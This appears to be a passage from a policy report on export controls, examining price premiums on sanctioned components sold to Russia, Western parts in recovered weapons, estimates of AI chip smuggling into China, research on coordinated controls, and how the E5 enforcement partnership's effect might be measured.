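The clearest evidence of higher prices concerns machinery. In a Bank of Finland study reported by Fortune (2025), the value of Chinese ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76 percent from 2021 to 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, so the average price about doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02). The export value alone would wrongly suggest that Russia was getting more bearings. The same researchers found that sellers in Turkey had raised prices of sanctioned goods by 25 to 55 percent compared with other exports, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

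In the July edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300 percent more than China's other customers did across the whole high-priority list. But the prices Russia paid all its suppliers were less than 50 percent above world prices for most of the war. The two figures use different benchmarks, and Russia's other suppliers charged it much less than China did.

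Both figures need careful interpretation. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better models or smaller quantities. A single customs code covers cheap and expensive products, so the average price also rises when buyers switch to better versions. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme values, and they make no causal claims.

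The premium on Chinese goods was smallest in tiers 1 and 2, which include all the chips. For chips, the best evidence of a markup comes from Kossek and Stewart, who found that the value of Russia's tier 1 imports had risen while their weight had fallen slightly. Chupilkin and colleagues estimated that the extra price increase for Western brands averaged about 25 percent across all kinds of goods. A factory with a fixed budget can buy 20 percent less when prices rise by 25 percent, though a government at war can raise the budget.

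*Working Around Sanctions*, by the CEPII researchers Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), reported similar results. For two-thirds of the strategic products studied, countries that had not imposed sanctions fully made up for Russia's lost imports, but Russia's import price index rose by 15.7 percent between the first and second quarters of 2022.

### What recovered parts can show

Trade records show what entered Russia, but not what ended up in weapons. Recovered wreckage provides some of that information. By January 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components. According to Bilousova and colleagues, producers in countries with export controls accounted for 95 percent of them. American companies accounted for 72 percent, and Chinese companies for only 4 percent. Ukrainian experts who had dismantled the weapons saw no clear sign that Russia was replacing advanced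 Western parts with Chinese or Russian ones.

The controls had therefore achieved little by then on the fourth measure of success, worse substitutes. Ukraine's government also estimated that Russia's missile production had risen from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023. Russia might have built even more without the controls, but examining wreckage cannot show how many missiles they prevented.

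The percentages are shares of the entries in a database, not of all the chips in Russian weapons. Investigators can examine only the parts they recover, and a part that occurs once in a missile may count as much as one that occurs fifty times. The percentages also classify each part by the company behind it, which may not be the company that sold it to Russia. Ukrinform's *Russia receives about 60% of critical components for defense industry from China* reported that, according to Ukraine's sanctions envoy, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, about 60 percent of the critical components and production tools for Russia's arms industry come from China. This is compatible with the 4 percent, since an American chip can reach Russia through a Chinese trader.

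It is harder to establish when a part reached Russia than who made it. In December 2022, Conflict Armament Research examined two Kh-101 cruise missiles that had hit Kyiv and concluded, with near certainty, that Russia had built them within the previous two months. *Russia's Military Capacity and the Role of Imported Components*, by the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions and KSE Institute, cites the missiles as proof that the parts were not from old stocks. The missiles don't prove this, because a factory can build a new missile with chips it has held since 2021. Russia had certainly stockpiled some parts. Its tier 1 imports from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million in December of that year, according to Risinger and colleagues.

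A date code on the chip itself is better evidence. Many manufacturers print the year and week of production on the package, and a chip made in late 2022 must have reached Russia after the controls began. A chip with an earlier code could have arrived before or after. If the manufacturer can match the lot number to its sales records, it may also be able to identify the first distributor. Tracing the chip further usually requires documents, since a chip carries no mark of the traders who handled it.

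### AI chips in China

Without wreckage to examine, researchers have to estimate how many AI chips reached China from court cases, press investigations and trade statistics.

The best current estimate of how much AI computing power has been smuggled into China is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and an older A100 counts as about a third of one. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

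The low end is close to what investigators have already documented. Indictments and press reports describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Any higher estimate depends on how much smuggling went unnoticed, which nobody can observe. The documented figure is also somewhat uncertain, because it includes allegations that no court has tested, and a chip missing from a data center in Malaysia may have gone somewhere other than China.

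The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It extrapolated from known cases using a model of how likely smuggling is to be discovered. The two estimates use different units and periods, so the larger 2026 figure is poor evidence that smuggling grew.

Trade statistics offer a partly independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling would explain the gap because exporters in Malaysia have much more reason to misreport the shipments than importers in China do.

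Some of the gap also has an innocent explanation. Customs services usually record imports by country of origin and exports by destination. If a Malaysian factory sells a server to a dealer in Hong Kong who sells it on to Shenzhen, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. The gap would be stronger evidence if it had been small before the American controls and had grown mainly for expensive servers.

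Malaysian customs seized 102 servers in 2026. If each held eight H100s, the seizure totaled 816 chips, or about one for every 800 that had already reached China, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

The American record of prosecutions is more substantial. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reported on 16 November 2026 that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The departments did not list the cases, but the Super Micro case presumably accounts for much of the value. Investigators are also looking further along the supply chain. In *US targets Singapore's Apex Logistics in widening probe*, Cheng (2026) reports that an American inquiry reached Apex Logistics, a Singapore freight company, in August, though this does not mean the company has been charged.

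Seventeen defendants have been charged, but that number, like the number of seizures, can rise either because agents work harder or because smugglers do more business. The charges suggest that some large networks now face a serious risk, but they don't show how many others remain or how much foreign agencies helped.

### Coordinated and unilateral controls

In October 2026 the economists Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão published a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on what countries gain by imposing export controls together. *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the economists combined American control classifications and licensing data with a model of world production and trade. In the model, goods can have civilian or military uses, industries buy from one another, and buyers can switch suppliers when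 one country restricts a product.

The economists then compared three scenarios: no country singles out adversaries for tighter controls, only the United States does, or several supplying countries do. Their main result is that coordinated controls cut the target's imports of controlled goods substantially more than American controls alone. This is because a buyer cut off by one supplying country can turn to another. If every country that makes a certain machine stops selling it, the buyer has to do without, use something worse or find a smuggler.

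They also estimated what controls cost exporters. Selling controlled goods abroad was expensive, but 15 to 29 log points less so for American exports to fellow members of the supplier groups, meaning that the higher cost is about 16 to 34 percent above the lower one. The estimate covers the whole burden of exporting, as inferred from trade using a model, so it is not a tariff or a percentage of shipments lost.

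Other research is consistent with this. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), an EU study of unilateral American controls on China's chip industry, found that American chip exports fell while the EU, Japan and Singapore exported more chipmaking equipment. Membership of the supplier groups also seems to help trade among members. *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026) found that membership between 1965 and 2010 was associated with increases in trade comparable to those from preferential trade agreements.

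All this work concerns shared rules, not shared enforcement, so it does not show whether a tip from BIS to the CBSA stops a diverted shipment. It does explain why the United States wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment, since their companies were the alternative suppliers. The result also comes from comparing simulated scenarios, and it depends on how easily buyers in the model can switch suppliers. In practice, controls that several countries adopt but barely enforce could work little better than controls that one country enforces well.

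### Separating the E5's effect from everything else

The five governments formed the E5 in June 2023, more than a year after the largest fall in Russia's imports and several months after most of the recovery, so it could not have caused either. The timing does not show what effect the partnership has had on imports since.

Evidence from the following months is mixed. Chupilkin and colleagues found that intermediaries' share of Russia's imports of Western brands, which had climbed steadily since the invasion, levelled off from mid-2023 at close to 40 percent. The E5 may have contributed to this, but the allies also expanded their common list of components that summer, and a new route may stop growing once buyers have what they need. However, the Russian records that Kossek and Stewart used show chip imports rising again toward the end of 2023, possibly because the E5 was failing or because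 weapons factories were ordering more.

Other pressures also grew. In December 2023, President Biden authorized penalties on foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. Companies also left Russia voluntarily, and Chupilkin and colleagues found that imports fell further for brands whose owners had announced they were leaving.

India is a rare case in which one measure stands out from the rest. Its monthly exports of tier 3 electronics to Russia rose from less than $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US Treasury had reportedly warned Indian banks about such trade in July, and by September exports had fallen to $7 million, according to Risinger and colleagues. The warning is a likely cause because the fall was sudden, confined to one country and close in time to the warning, though exports may have fallen because Indian sellers had finished a few large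 orders. The E5 had no known part in the fall.

Researchers could estimate the E5's effect by comparing its members with an ally outside the group, whose trade would indicate what might have happened without it. Suppose 10 percent of the chips that Canada and Japan each sold to Turkey before June 2023 ended up in Russia. A year later, the share is 5 percent for Canada and 8 percent for Japan. Bank penalties and diplomatic pressure on Turkey would have affected both, so the extra three-point fall in Canada's share is a first estimate of what the E5 added. Ito's method of matching a transit country's purchases to its sales could give rough estimates of those shares.

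The comparison would still have flaws. Japan belongs to the G7 sub-group and cooperates with BIS in other ways, which would make the E5 look less effective than it is. Smugglers who found Canada difficult might move to Japan, which would make the E5 look more effective even if just as many chips reached Russia. Because the E5 has only five members, one unusual country could also change the result.

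Random inspections would measure diversion better than BIS's end-use checks, which target risky shipments. If the five governments chose 1,000 shipments of listed goods at random each year and followed them to the end user, a fall in diversion from 5 to 3 percent would be statistically significant more often than not. But 1,000 checks is more than half the number BIS now does in a year, and many would be of honest buyers.

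It would be much cheaper for each agency to keep a log. For each tip from a partner, an officer would record whether the agency had already flagged the shipment or the buyer, and later what happened to the goods. The E5 members could publish the totals without naming anyone. If most of the shipments they stopped after a tip had raised no suspicion beforehand, that would be the first direct evidence that the E5 catches goods its members would have missed.
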